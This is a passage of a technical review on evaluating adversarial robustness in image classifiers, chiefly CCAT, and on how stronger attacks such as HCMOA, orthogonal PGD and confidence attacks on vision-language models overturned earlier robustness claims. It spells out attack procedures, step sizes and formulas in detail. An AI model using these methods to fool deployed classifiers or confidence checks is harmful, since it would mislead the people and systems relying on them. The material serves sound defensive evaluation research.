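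The need for so many iterations is harder to explain. A run that moves steadily in one direction from the original image reaches the limit in 39 iterations, yet most of the errors on SVHN appeared only after 200, so covering distance can't account for all the extra iterations. More likely, the attack follows a winding path on which the best direction for each of the image's 3,072 numbers keeps changing, and backtracking undoes many of its steps. The published results don't include the paths, so this is a guess.

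### Two explanations for a slow attack

An attack may be slow because few images have confident adversarial examples, in which case the network is robust on the rest. It may also be slow because many images have them but the optimiser usually fails to find them. In that case the network is vulnerable, and a better attack will eventually find them.

We can't distinguish these explanations by the error found with a fixed budget. Suppose that in two imaginary networks, each run of the attack has the same independent chance of finding an adversarial example for every vulnerable image.

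| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| images with a confident adversarial example | 40% | 100% |
| chance that one run finds it | 31% | 4.4% |
| error after 1 run | 12% | 4% |
| error after 11 runs | 39% | 39% |
| error after 100 runs | 40% | 99% |

An evaluator who stops after 11 runs reports the same error for both networks, although A is robust on 60% of the images and B on none. After a single run, B looks safer than A. The evaluator could tell them apart by plotting the error against the number of runs, because the eleventh run adds almost nothing for A and nearly three percentage points for B. But the plot would not reveal further adversarial examples for A if each run had only a one-in-a-million chance of finding them, because A's curve would look just as flat.

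Both explanations can hold for the same network. CCAT's low confidence may protect some images completely and only hide the adversarial examples of others.

### Tests for missed adversarial examples

CCAT's gradients are exact, and it has no step, such as rounding, that masks them by design. But Athalye and colleagues note that a defence built only from differentiable operations can still mask gradients if following its gradient does not lead to the highest loss overall. This happens in the one-dimensional CCAT network.

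They describe five warning signs of masked gradients. The table lists these and three other tests, along with what the original CCAT experiments included.

| Test | Warning sign | Original experiments on CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| more iterations | error keeps growing | up to 2,000 iterations in one run; error levelled off |
| one-step attack | does better than an iterative attack | none |
| larger limit | success hardly increases | several limits; hardly any increase under some L2 limits |
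| no limit | success stays below 100% | none |
| attacks without gradients | do better than gradient attacks | several; did better on CIFAR-10 at twice the training limit |
| random sampling, 100,000 points or more | finds examples where gradient attacks fail | 5,000 points, with no separate results |
| adversarial examples from another network | do better than a direct attack | none |
| planted adversarial example | attack misses it | none; the test dates from 2022 |

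Raising the number of iterations is the easiest test, but it made CCAT look more robust than it was. On SVHN, a single run levelled off while runs from other starting points kept finding new errors. In the one-dimensional example, a run starting from 20 units stops improving once it reaches the limit, however many iterations are added. The test is useful only if the evaluator also increases the number of starting points until the error stops growing.

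The results for larger limits are more worrying. For SVHN, the supplementary results of Stutz and colleagues give the error for three L2 limits:

| L2 limit on SVHN | AT-50% | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 92.0% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 28.3% |

Raising the limit from 1 to 2 increased the error from PGD-Conf alone only from 21.4% to 21.9%. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised CCAT's total error from 50.4% to 51.5% and AT-50%'s from 73.9% to 98.4%. CCAT's small increase is at least partly a failure of the search, because at the limit of 2 the L2 attacks missed adversarial examples that the L∞ attacks had found. It therefore can't be explained entirely by CCAT's intended behaviour, which is to have low confidence farther from the image and so leave nothing new for the attack to find.

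An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should always succeed. Under an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, and an ordinary classifier can give that image only one label. CCAT could reject the grey image, so the test needs a limit of 1, at which the attacker can replace the image with any other. Any confidently classified photograph of another class is then a valid adversarial example, and an attack that doesn't find one is failing. Running PGD-Conf with this limit would have checked the optimiser using little compute.

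Attacks that don't use the network's gradients gave mixed results. Under the training limit, these black-box attacks found far fewer errors than PGD-Conf on SVHN and caused an error of only 0.3% on MNIST, so neither result shows the warning sign. It did appear on CIFAR-10 at twice the training limit. The SVHN and MNIST results are also weaker evidence than they look. When a defence rounds its input, the underlying function still has a slope, which an attack can follow by comparing outputs. But if CCAT's output is itself nearly flat, black-box attacks have little to follow and can fail for the same reason as PGD-Conf.

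Adversarial training can show the same sign. For AT-50% on MNIST with an L2 limit of 3, PGD-CE caused an error of 11.5% and PGD-Conf 0.2%, while the black-box attacks reached 80.1%. Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial training does not obscure gradients, but they tested it on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit, so their conclusion may not hold for other datasets and distances.

Random sampling can find adversarial examples that are common but that gradient-based attacks miss. It is unlikely to find narrow peaks, as the odds of six in a million illustrate. A sample of 5,000 points is also well below the 100,000 or more that Athalye and colleagues suggest.

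A transfer attack makes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. This exposed a weakness in thermometer encoding, and it could get around the flat region of CCAT's loss by using the gradients of an adversarially trained network. However, the images would also have to make CCAT highly confident, and the other network's gradients don't optimise for that. They might be more useful as starting points for PGD-Conf than as finished attacks.

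### Planting an adversarial example

All these tests rely on indirect signs that an attack is too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They modify the network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds it. If it doesn't, the failure can't be due to robustness. Their binarization test works as follows for each test image.

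1. Sample many points inside the ε-ball, usually 999, and one point at a corner of it.
2. Run all of them, and the original image, through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original image and the inside points and one for the corner point. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Attack the new two-class network with the same attack that the defence's inventors used. The corner point is a guaranteed solution.
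5. Try random points as well, to measure how easy the task is.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. They can make the task harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the corner point, which shrinks the region that counts as a success. A high score is weak evidence of a strong attack if random points succeed nearly as often.

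They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and 11 failed. One of the failed evaluations had reported 60.15% robust accuracy for a 2021 defence that nobody had yet broken. The attack in that evaluation found the planted example only 4% of the time, and its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

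Defences that reject inputs need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector, which decides what to reject, must also accept the planted point. But a detector built for the original task may reject hardly anything in the new one, so an attack that ignores it could still score well. In the inverted version, the attack must therefore find a point that the detector rejects. An attack has to pass both versions. For ML-LOO, a detector based on how much each input feature contributes to the prediction, the original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

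Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. Two faulty evaluations passed it. In one, the attack tried to move the network away from its predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. In the other, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy. An attack can also break a defence without passing the test. Four of the improved attacks greatly reduced the measured robustness but still failed, and their failure suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

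Zimmermann and colleagues did not test CCAT, and their method might be difficult to adapt to it. The standard version needs a corner point that passes the confidence threshold, but CCAT's training targets are uniform at exactly the corners' distance from the image, so random sampling might seldom find one. The new last layer would also lack CCAT's training for low confidence, and an attack might find the planted point easily while still missing narrow peaks in the original output. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend that defenders design their own version when the standard one doesn't fit. For CCAT, defenders could retrain a copy of the network to be confident in a wrong class at one known point near each image, then count how often PGD-Conf finds that point.

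## Did stronger attacks published later remove the advantage?

Stronger attacks removed CCAT's advantage on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, 2023) trained new CCAT networks and attacked them with a better search, which found many confident adversarial examples that PGD with backtracking had missed. Under the same attacks, adversarial training with a reject option did about as well as CCAT on SVHN at the perturbation limit used in training, and much better on CIFAR-10. CCAT kept a large advantage only on MNIST, against perturbations larger than those used in training.

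### A targeted attack with several step sizes

Chen and colleagues call their attack the High Confidence Misclassification Outer Attack (HCMOA). It is an "outer" attack because it searches the whole ε-ball for an image that the classifier mislabels with enough confidence to pass the threshold. A separate "inner" attack tries to make the classifier reject an image after a much smaller change. For an image from SVHN or CIFAR-10, HCMOA works as follows.

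1. Pick one of the nine wrong classes, j, and one of three step sizes: 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001.
2. Start at the original image, or at a random point drawn the way Stutz and colleagues drew theirs.
3. Take 200 steps of PGD with momentum to maximise log f_j(x + δ), the logarithm of the probability of class j, and keep the best point found along the way.
4. Repeat with five random restarts, and then for every other wrong class.
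5. Keep the wrong class that reached the highest probability.
6. Repeat all of this for the other two step sizes, and count the image as an error if any of the three gives a wrong label that passes the threshold.

On MNIST, where the permitted changes are larger, the step sizes are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.005.

Because each run has a fixed target, HCMOA can't get stuck on one unpromising wrong class the way PGD-Conf can. Trying several step sizes also helps, because the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which size suits the network. Backtracking can only reduce its initial step of 0.001, whereas HCMOA also tries steps five and ten times as large. The logarithm probably matters less, because it changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

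For comparison, Chen and colleagues also ran PGD with backtracking, using the original experiments' settings. The compute figures below follow from the two descriptions.

| | PGD with backtracking | HCMOA |
|---|---|---|
| runs per image | 10 | 135 (9 classes × 3 step sizes × 5 restarts) |
| iterations per run | 1,000 | 200 |
| passes per iteration | 3 | 2 |
| passes per image | 30,000 | 54,000 |

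If the run from the original image is in addition to the random restarts, the totals are 33,000 and 64,800. Either way, HCMOA takes nearly twice as much computation, which may explain part of its success. Chen and colleagues did not test the targets, the step sizes and the extra runs separately, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. The results do show that an attack can succeed against CCAT with runs of only 200 iterations and without backtracking, which Stutz and colleagues had called essential.

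### CCAT under the new attack

Chen and colleagues measure robustness with detection. An image counts as robust if the classifier accepts the original and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy within the limit. They set the rejection threshold so that the classifier rejects 1% of the clean images it gets right on MNIST and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

The "seen" and "unseen" attacks in their experiments are all L∞ attacks. Seen attacks use the limit from training, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets, while unseen attacks use a larger limit, 0.4 on MNIST and 16/255 on the others. Stutz and colleagues had used "unseen" more broadly, to include L2, L1 and L0 attacks. The table gives CCAT's robustness with detection, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

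| Dataset | Seen, PGD with backtracking | Seen, HCMOA | Unseen, PGD with backtracking | Unseen, HCMOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.5% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 64.1% | 45.3% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The most striking result was on SVHN, where doubling the limit lowered CCAT's robustness by less than two points under PGD with backtracking and by 36 under HCMOA. Athalye and colleagues listed a success rate that hardly rises with the limit as a warning sign of masked gradients, and it correctly indicated them here. At the larger limit, the network had confident adversarial examples for nearly every image, but PGD with backtracking found them for little more than a third.

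These percentages cannot be compared directly with those from the original experiments, which used a different threshold, a slightly smaller limit and a different denominator. The two attacks can be compared within the new experiments because both targeted the same networks. However, Chen and colleagues attacked only 1,000 images per dataset and ran everything once with fixed random seeds, so their results don't show how much another CCAT network would differ.

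They also tested no L2, L1 or L0 attacks, where CCAT's original lead was largest. The L∞ results also limit how robust CCAT can be to L2 attacks, because every seen attack on SVHN and CIFAR-10 stays within the L2 limit of 2 that Stutz and colleagues used. Within that limit, these CCAT networks can be robust on at most 45.3% of the SVHN images and 27.7% of the CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training had almost no robustness within that limit in the original experiments, so CCAT may well keep some of its L2 advantage.

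### Adversarial training under the same attacks

CCAT's drop in robustness would matter less to the comparison if adversarial training had dropped as much. Chen and colleagues therefore gave adversarially trained networks a confidence threshold, chosen by the same rule as CCAT's, and attacked all the networks with both HCMOA and AutoAttack. The table gives robustness with detection, counting an image as an error if either attack succeeded.

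| Method | MNIST, seen | MNIST, unseen | SVHN, seen | SVHN, unseen | CIFAR-10, seen | CIFAR-10, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training, no rejection | 84.7% | 0.0% | 45.1% | 11.7% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| adversarial training with threshold | 91.6% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 11.8% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| TRADES with threshold | 94.0% | 0.0% | 52.9% | 12.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| CCAT | 83.2% | 75.5% | 45.3% | 5.5% | 27.7% | 8.8% |

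CCAT is ahead only on MNIST at the larger limit, where its lead is very large because adversarial training fails on every image. On SVHN at the training limit, the difference between the two is too small to be meaningful with 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10 at the same limit, adversarial training leads by 22 points. An evaluator who trusted PGD with backtracking would have recorded 64.1% for CCAT on SVHN and probably declared it the more robust method.

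On SVHN, CCAT's figure for unseen attacks is 5.5% here, down from 9.1% under HCMOA alone. AutoAttack was not designed with rejection in mind, but it must have found confident adversarial examples that HCMOA missed. HCMOA is therefore not the strongest possible attack on CCAT either, and all the CCAT figures in the table are upper bounds.

The SVHN comparison is fairly even because both methods trained the same small network, a ResNet-20, for 200 epochs with the same learning rate schedule. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training used a recipe from later work on tuning it, with a penalty on large weights and only 110 epochs. It stopped ten epochs after the first large cut in the learning rate, close to the point where Rice and colleagues had found the lowest robust error. CCAT kept its original settings and trained for 200 epochs. Better tuning might have helped CCAT, but the gap is nearly three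 times the gain adversarial training got from early stopping.

Chen and colleagues did not report results for PGD with backtracking against adversarial training, so their results alone can't show that this attack hurt CCAT more than it would have hurt adversarial training. The original experiments suggest that it did, since one good attack run had already found most of the known errors in AT-50% on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

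CCAT remained more accurate than adversarial training on clean images. On CIFAR-10 it rejected 9.1% of the clean test images and labelled 93.2% of the rest correctly, while adversarial training with a threshold rejected 13.0% and labelled 90.6% of the rest correctly. On SVHN, CCAT also rejected fewer clean images and made fewer mistakes on those it accepted.

### The cost of rejecting barely changed images

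Chen and colleagues object that robustness with detection gives no penalty for rejecting an altered image, even though a person may then have to take over. They argue that the penalty should be larger for rejecting a slightly altered image, which a good classifier can still label, than for rejecting a heavily altered one, where rejection may be the best available response.

Their measure uses a number α between 0 and 1. For changes up to α · ε, both a wrong label and a rejection count as errors. For changes between α · ε and ε, only a wrong label that the classifier accepts counts. At α = 0 the measure is the error for robustness with detection, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary robust error, which counts every rejection as a mistake. Plotting the error for all values of α shows how a classifier would do if rejections were penalised more or less heavily.

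The next table gives this error under seen attacks. The second column converts α · ε into brightness levels out of 255.

| α | Rejection counts as an error up to | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | 53.9% | 54.7% | 50.0% | 72.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 levels | 53.9% | 62.9% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 levels | 53.9% | 100% | 50.1% | 100% |

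An attacker can make CCAT reject or mislabel every image in both tests by changing each pixel value by less than half a brightness level, too little for an ordinary image file to record. The same change adds almost no errors to those already counted for adversarial training. On MNIST, an attacker can make CCAT reject 99.3% of the images with changes no larger than 0.02, though it rejects only 1.8% of the clean images.

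This behaviour follows from CCAT's training targets, which fall steeply with small changes to the original image, and an attacker can look for the change that lowers the network's confidence fastest. The measure describes this worst case, so it doesn't mean that CCAT rejects every photograph with a little camera noise. But an attacker could easily use such changes to overload the people checking rejected images.

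Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, saw the same tendency with weaker attacks. Their own method, RMAggNet, tries to correct some errors before rejecting an image. For MNIST, it trains 16 networks, each of which detects whether the image belongs to a particular set of digits. Their outputs form a 16-bit string. Each digit has its own codeword, and any two codewords differ in at least eight bits. If an attack flips three bits or fewer, the nearest codeword is still the right one and the classifier returns its label. If no codeword is near enough, the classifier rejects the image.

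In one test, Fentham and colleagues used a separate network to make adversarial images with an L∞ limit of 0.05. RMAggNet labelled 97.6% of them correctly and 1.6% wrongly. CCAT would have labelled 91.2% correctly without a confidence threshold, but with a threshold of 0.3 it rejected them all. CCAT did better when the L∞ limit was raised to 0.3, where it still rejected every image while RMAggNet labelled at least 43.5% wrongly. These results are good evidence that CCAT rejects images it could have classified, but poor evidence that it is robust, because the attacks came from a standard software library and did not aim for high confidence in a wrong class.

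### Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

Chen and colleagues propose consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), a defence that starts from an adversarially trained network and adds a check each time the network classifies an image. CPR does not use confidence.

1. Classify the input as usual.
2. Run a short PGD attack on the input, within a small radius, to try to change the predicted label.
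3. If the label changes, reject the input. If it stays the same, return it.

The check rejects inputs close to the network's decision boundary, and an attacker usually can't push an image far past it. Suppose the attacker's limit is 8 brightness levels, the check has a radius of 2, and an image lies 6.4 levels from the boundary. The attacker can get at most 1.6 levels past the boundary, which is enough to get a wrong label without the check but is still within the range the check rejects. Changes smaller than 4.4 levels leave the image more than 2 levels short of the boundary, so the classifier accepts it and labels it correctly. CPR therefore tends to reject larger changes and classify smaller ones, the opposite of what CCAT does.

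Chen and colleagues prove a bound for two classes. If the radius of the check is δ · ε, the error of the new classifier at a given α is at most the ordinary robust error of the original network under the limit

ε′ = max( (α + δ) · ε, (1 − δ) · ε )

For small α, the second term determines the bound, so the check has the same effect as shrinking the attacker's limit by the fraction δ. For large α, the first term determines it, and the bound can exceed the original network's robust error because the check rejects images that the network would have labelled correctly. The proof assumes that the check finds any nearby change of label, but PGD can miss one.

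On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the check uses ten PGD steps and a radius of 0.0055 (about 1.4 pixel levels). With these settings, it rejects roughly 5% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. The results use the same measure as before.

| Method | MNIST, seen | MNIST, unseen | SVHN, seen | SVHN, unseen | CIFAR-10, seen | CIFAR-10, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training with CPR | 96.1% | 90.4% | 55.8% | 14.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
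| TRADES with CPR | 95.8% | 86.7% | 62.0% | 18.7% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

CPR does better than CCAT in every column, including the one where CCAT had beaten adversarial training. But if every rejection counts as an error, CPR does slightly worse than plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (at most 44.4%, compared with 47.6%) and far worse on MNIST (at most 12.3%, compared with 84.7%). Most of its success on MNIST therefore comes from rejecting heavily altered digits. CPR also needs 22 passes through the network for each classification, instead of one.

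These figures deserve the same caution as the original ones for CCAT, since Chen and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks on it. CPR runs an optimisation procedure on every input, which would exclude it from the RobustBench ranking. To attack it, they ran the check normally in the forward pass and ignored its effect on the gradient in the backward pass. With ten PGD steps inside the check, each attack step takes about twelve times as much computation as a step against an ordinary network. For adversarial training with CPR on CIFAR-10, robustness was 57.4% under this adapted attack and 57.5% under HCMOA, which ignores the check. Either a simple attack misses few errors by ignoring the check, or the approximate gradient is too crude to exploit it.

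### What a robust detector implies

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) uses a mathematical reduction to work out how much more robust a classifier should be if it may reject inputs. The reduction turns any detector (a classifier with a reject option) that is robust at distance ε into a classifier without rejection that is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the new classifier works as follows.

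1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return the same label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust for an original image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. The search must succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find another image x′ first, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so the new classifier still returns the right label. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

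The new classifier is impractical because nobody knows how to search the whole region around an image reliably, but Tramèr argues that it is still informative. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that robustness on new images is limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation. The reduction uses more computation at test time but no extra data. If even unlimited computation at test time would not produce a much better classifier, then a detector that implies one probably works less well than claimed.

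Under the reduction, a claim of 90% robustness with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known result for such a classifier at the time, without extra images, was about 79%. Researchers would have been suspicious of a claim to have reached 90%, so they should be equally suspicious of the detection claim that implies it.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. One detector's CIFAR-10 results implied 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. Another was reported to resist changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different class. Most of these detectors had been tested only against attacks that did not try to evade them, and later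 attacks broke several.

CCAT is not among the 14, but we can apply the test to its results. Under PGD with backtracking, Chen and colleagues measured 43.7% robustness with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which implies a classifier with 43.7% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% already achieved. The 38.2% at 16/255 implies 38.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, below the 47.6% of their own small adversarially trained network. Neither figure would have raised suspicion, yet HCMOA reduced the second to 8.8%. The test can therefore reveal implausibly high claims, but passing it doesn't confirm that a claim is correct.

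Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε if the detector rejects every input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. CPR applies the same idea with a smaller radius and an approximate search. With a radius of ε/2, the detector would also reject every clean image that close to the boundary, so its clean accuracy could be no better than the classifier's robust accuracy. By this construction, the best classifier at 4/255 would yield a detector with about 79% robustness at 8/255, compared with 27.7% for CCAT and 57.1% for the better version of CPR, though those two used much smaller networks. Such a detector may be too slow to build, but it shows that a reject option could provide much more robustness on CIFAR-10 than CCAT does.

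### Attacks on other detectors and confidence scores

When a detector is separate from the classifier, an attacker must make the classifier produce a wrong label and keep the detector from flagging the input. Attacks usually add these two objectives, with a weight λ setting their balance. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this often fails. With a poor choice of λ, the attack can use its permitted change to the input to fool the detector by a wide margin while the label stays correct, or to fool the classifier by a wide margin while the detector still flags the input. The best λ may also change during a run.

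Their remedy is to work on one task at a time. As long as the label is still correct, the attack follows the classifier's gradient, and once the label is wrong it follows the detector's. The two gradients often point in opposite directions, so each step could undo the last. The attack therefore removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other. In symbols, with g₁ for the gradient in use and g₂ for the other:

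g₁ − ( (g₁ · g₂) / (g₂ · g₂) ) · g₂

The resulting step makes progress on one task while leaving the other nearly unchanged.

With this attack, Bryniarski and colleagues broke four previously unbroken detectors. They reduced the accuracy of each protected classifier to 0%, while the detector did worse than random guessing. One of the four plants decoy patterns in the network to lure attackers into making changes that are easy to recognise. Earlier attacks had succeeded against it 2% of the time at an L∞ limit of 0.01, and the new one succeeded every time at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detectors had resisted earlier attacks because those attacks used a badly posed objective. With the objective corrected, the attacks on CIFAR-10 took a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

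CCAT was not one of the four, and it has no separate detector. An attacker who raises one wrong class's probability far enough both changes the label and passes the confidence threshold, so the two tasks never conflict. CCAT is hard to attack because the objective the attacker optimises is nearly flat, and removing the conflict between gradients would not change that.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different way to repair confidence. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method combines confidence with "true confidence", the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The two are equal when the predicted label is right. When the label is wrong and the confidence is above one half, the true confidence must be below one half, so a threshold of one half on true confidence would perfectly separate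 right from wrong among these high-confidence predictions. The correct class is unknown at test time, so the method trains an extra output to estimate how much to reduce the confidence, and multiplies the confidence by that estimate.

The guarantee covers the exact quantity, but an attacker can target the estimate. Chen and colleagues did so by maximising the product for each wrong class in turn. Under seen attacks, the defence kept 48.8% robustness with detection on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on SVHN, slightly less than adversarial training with an ordinary confidence threshold. On MNIST at the larger limit, both defences had no robustness with detection. In these tests, the learned correction gave no measurable benefit over the ordinary threshold.

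Recent work suggests that confidence remains easy to manipulate in much larger models. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses PGD to attack four models that answer written questions about an image. The attack changes the image within an L∞ limit of 8/255. It lowers the model's confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, while leaving every character of the answer the same.

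Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested seven methods of estimating a model's confidence, including the probability of the answer and small classifiers trained on the model's internal features. They measured how often each method scored a correct answer above a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The typical method did this 72% to 83% of the time before the attack, depending on the model and question set, and at most 9% of the time afterwards. The attacker in this test knew which answers were correct. An attack that guessed this from the model's original confidence did less damage, but still pushed both methods it was tried on below 50% for every model and question set.

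Attacks of this kind predate CCAT's re-evaluation. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trace theirs to ACE, a 2021 attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that altered an image classifier's confidence without changing its label. The four models in the new study did not have CCAT's training, so the results don't measure what that training would achieve. The nearest comparison is with the small classifiers that Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained on adversarial examples to make their confidence scores harder to manipulate. The training worked only to the extent that the classifiers became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on unaltered images. CCAT avoided that trade-off on clean images, where its accuracy stayed high. It did not avoid it on slightly altered images, because its low confidence there no longer separates the images it would label correctly from those it would get wrong.

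## Have other newer defences been harder to attack than adversarial training?

Several newer defences have been harder to attack than adversarial training, in that attackers needed more steps, more restarts or a specially designed attack. Against these stronger attacks, most proved no more robust than adversarial training, and some had almost no robustness. CCAT therefore fits a common pattern, though nobody can say exactly how common, because researchers have more reason to re-test a defence with surprising results than one with ordinary results.

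### Adversarial logit pairing

The closest parallel to CCAT is adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Logits are the raw class scores that go into softmax. ALP trains the network to give an image and its altered copy similar logits, by minimising

L(x, y) + λ · D( z(x), z(x + δ*) )

Here z is the logits, D is the distance between two sets of logits, λ is the weight of the penalty, and δ* is the change that the training attack found. TRADES later used a similar penalty. ALP's training attack looks for a change that produces one particular wrong label, so it can miss changes that produce other labels.

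Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing (ALP) had 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with an L∞ limit of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the public attack code on a public ALP network and found that accuracy dropped considerably when they raised the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100. Their own version of PGD, with up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of the images.

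A network with ordinary training also had roughly 0% accuracy at that limit, but the attack on it converged in fewer steps. ALP had slowed the attack without making the network more robust. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images, the ALP network's surface was sometimes bumpier, with a dip close to the original image, which would explain why gradient steps made slow progress.

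The result from Engstrom and colleagues has two limitations. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from networks other than the ones attacked, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues also didn't attack an adversarially trained network, so only the original tests support the 1.5% figure.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) compared ALP with adversarial training under the same attacks in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They also tested logit squeezing, a method from the ALP paper that penalises large logits and takes less compute because it needs no adversarial examples. For each dataset, they searched for the best attack step size and number of steps, then added restarts. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images.

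| Images | Training | Default attack, one run | Longer attack, one run | Longer attack, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | AT-100% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALP | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AT-50% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | AT-100% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
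| Tiny ImageNet | public ALP network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AT-50% with ALP | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AT-50% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AT-100% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps. The longer attack took 200 steps, each about twenty times as large, and was run up to 10,000 times. It therefore needed up to 4 million passes per image, compared with 80 for the default. On the other two datasets, the attack grew from 10 steps to 400, with up to 100 runs. The perturbation limit on those datasets was 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10, which is why even adversarial training has low accuracy there.

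The short attack gave the wrong ranking of the defences. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing was 11 points better than AT-100% after 10 steps but 5 points worse after the full attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the public ALP network went from 6 points ahead of AT-100% to almost 13 behind. Adversarial training also lost accuracy, including more than half of it on CIFAR-10, but most of that loss came from the longer run, and the 99 restarts removed less than one more point. On MNIST, logit squeezing still had 39.0% accuracy after the longer run, but restarts removed nearly all of it.

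ALP kept part of its advantage. On CIFAR-10 its robust accuracy was 10.7%, 3.4 points higher than AT-50%'s, and the many extra runs lowered it by only one point. On Tiny ImageNet, adding ALP to AT-50% raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%, though AT-100% without ALP did better than both. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether these gains came from true robustness or from a distortion of the loss that their attack had not overcome. The gains are far smaller than the 26 points Kannan and colleagues claimed on ImageNet.

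### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Logit pairing failed against ordinary PGD with better settings. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 were a harder test, because their inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on nearly all of them. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas and published the result for every one, so their sample is less biased towards failures than most, although it left out ordinary variants of adversarial training.

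One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, is designed to obstruct gradients. In each layer, the network keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the output jumps. The loss therefore changes in steps along any direction, and the gradient describes only the step the image is on. Running PGD for 400 iterations instead of 40 didn't solve this. The loss still went up and down erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

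Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-winners-take-all by estimating the overall slope of the loss around each image. At each of 100 steps, they compared the network's outputs at 20,000 random points around the current image and moved in the direction in which the loss rose on average, which takes about two million evaluations per image. The attack reduced the robust accuracy of the version that included adversarial training from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The same type of network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding k-winners-take-all removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training would have given.

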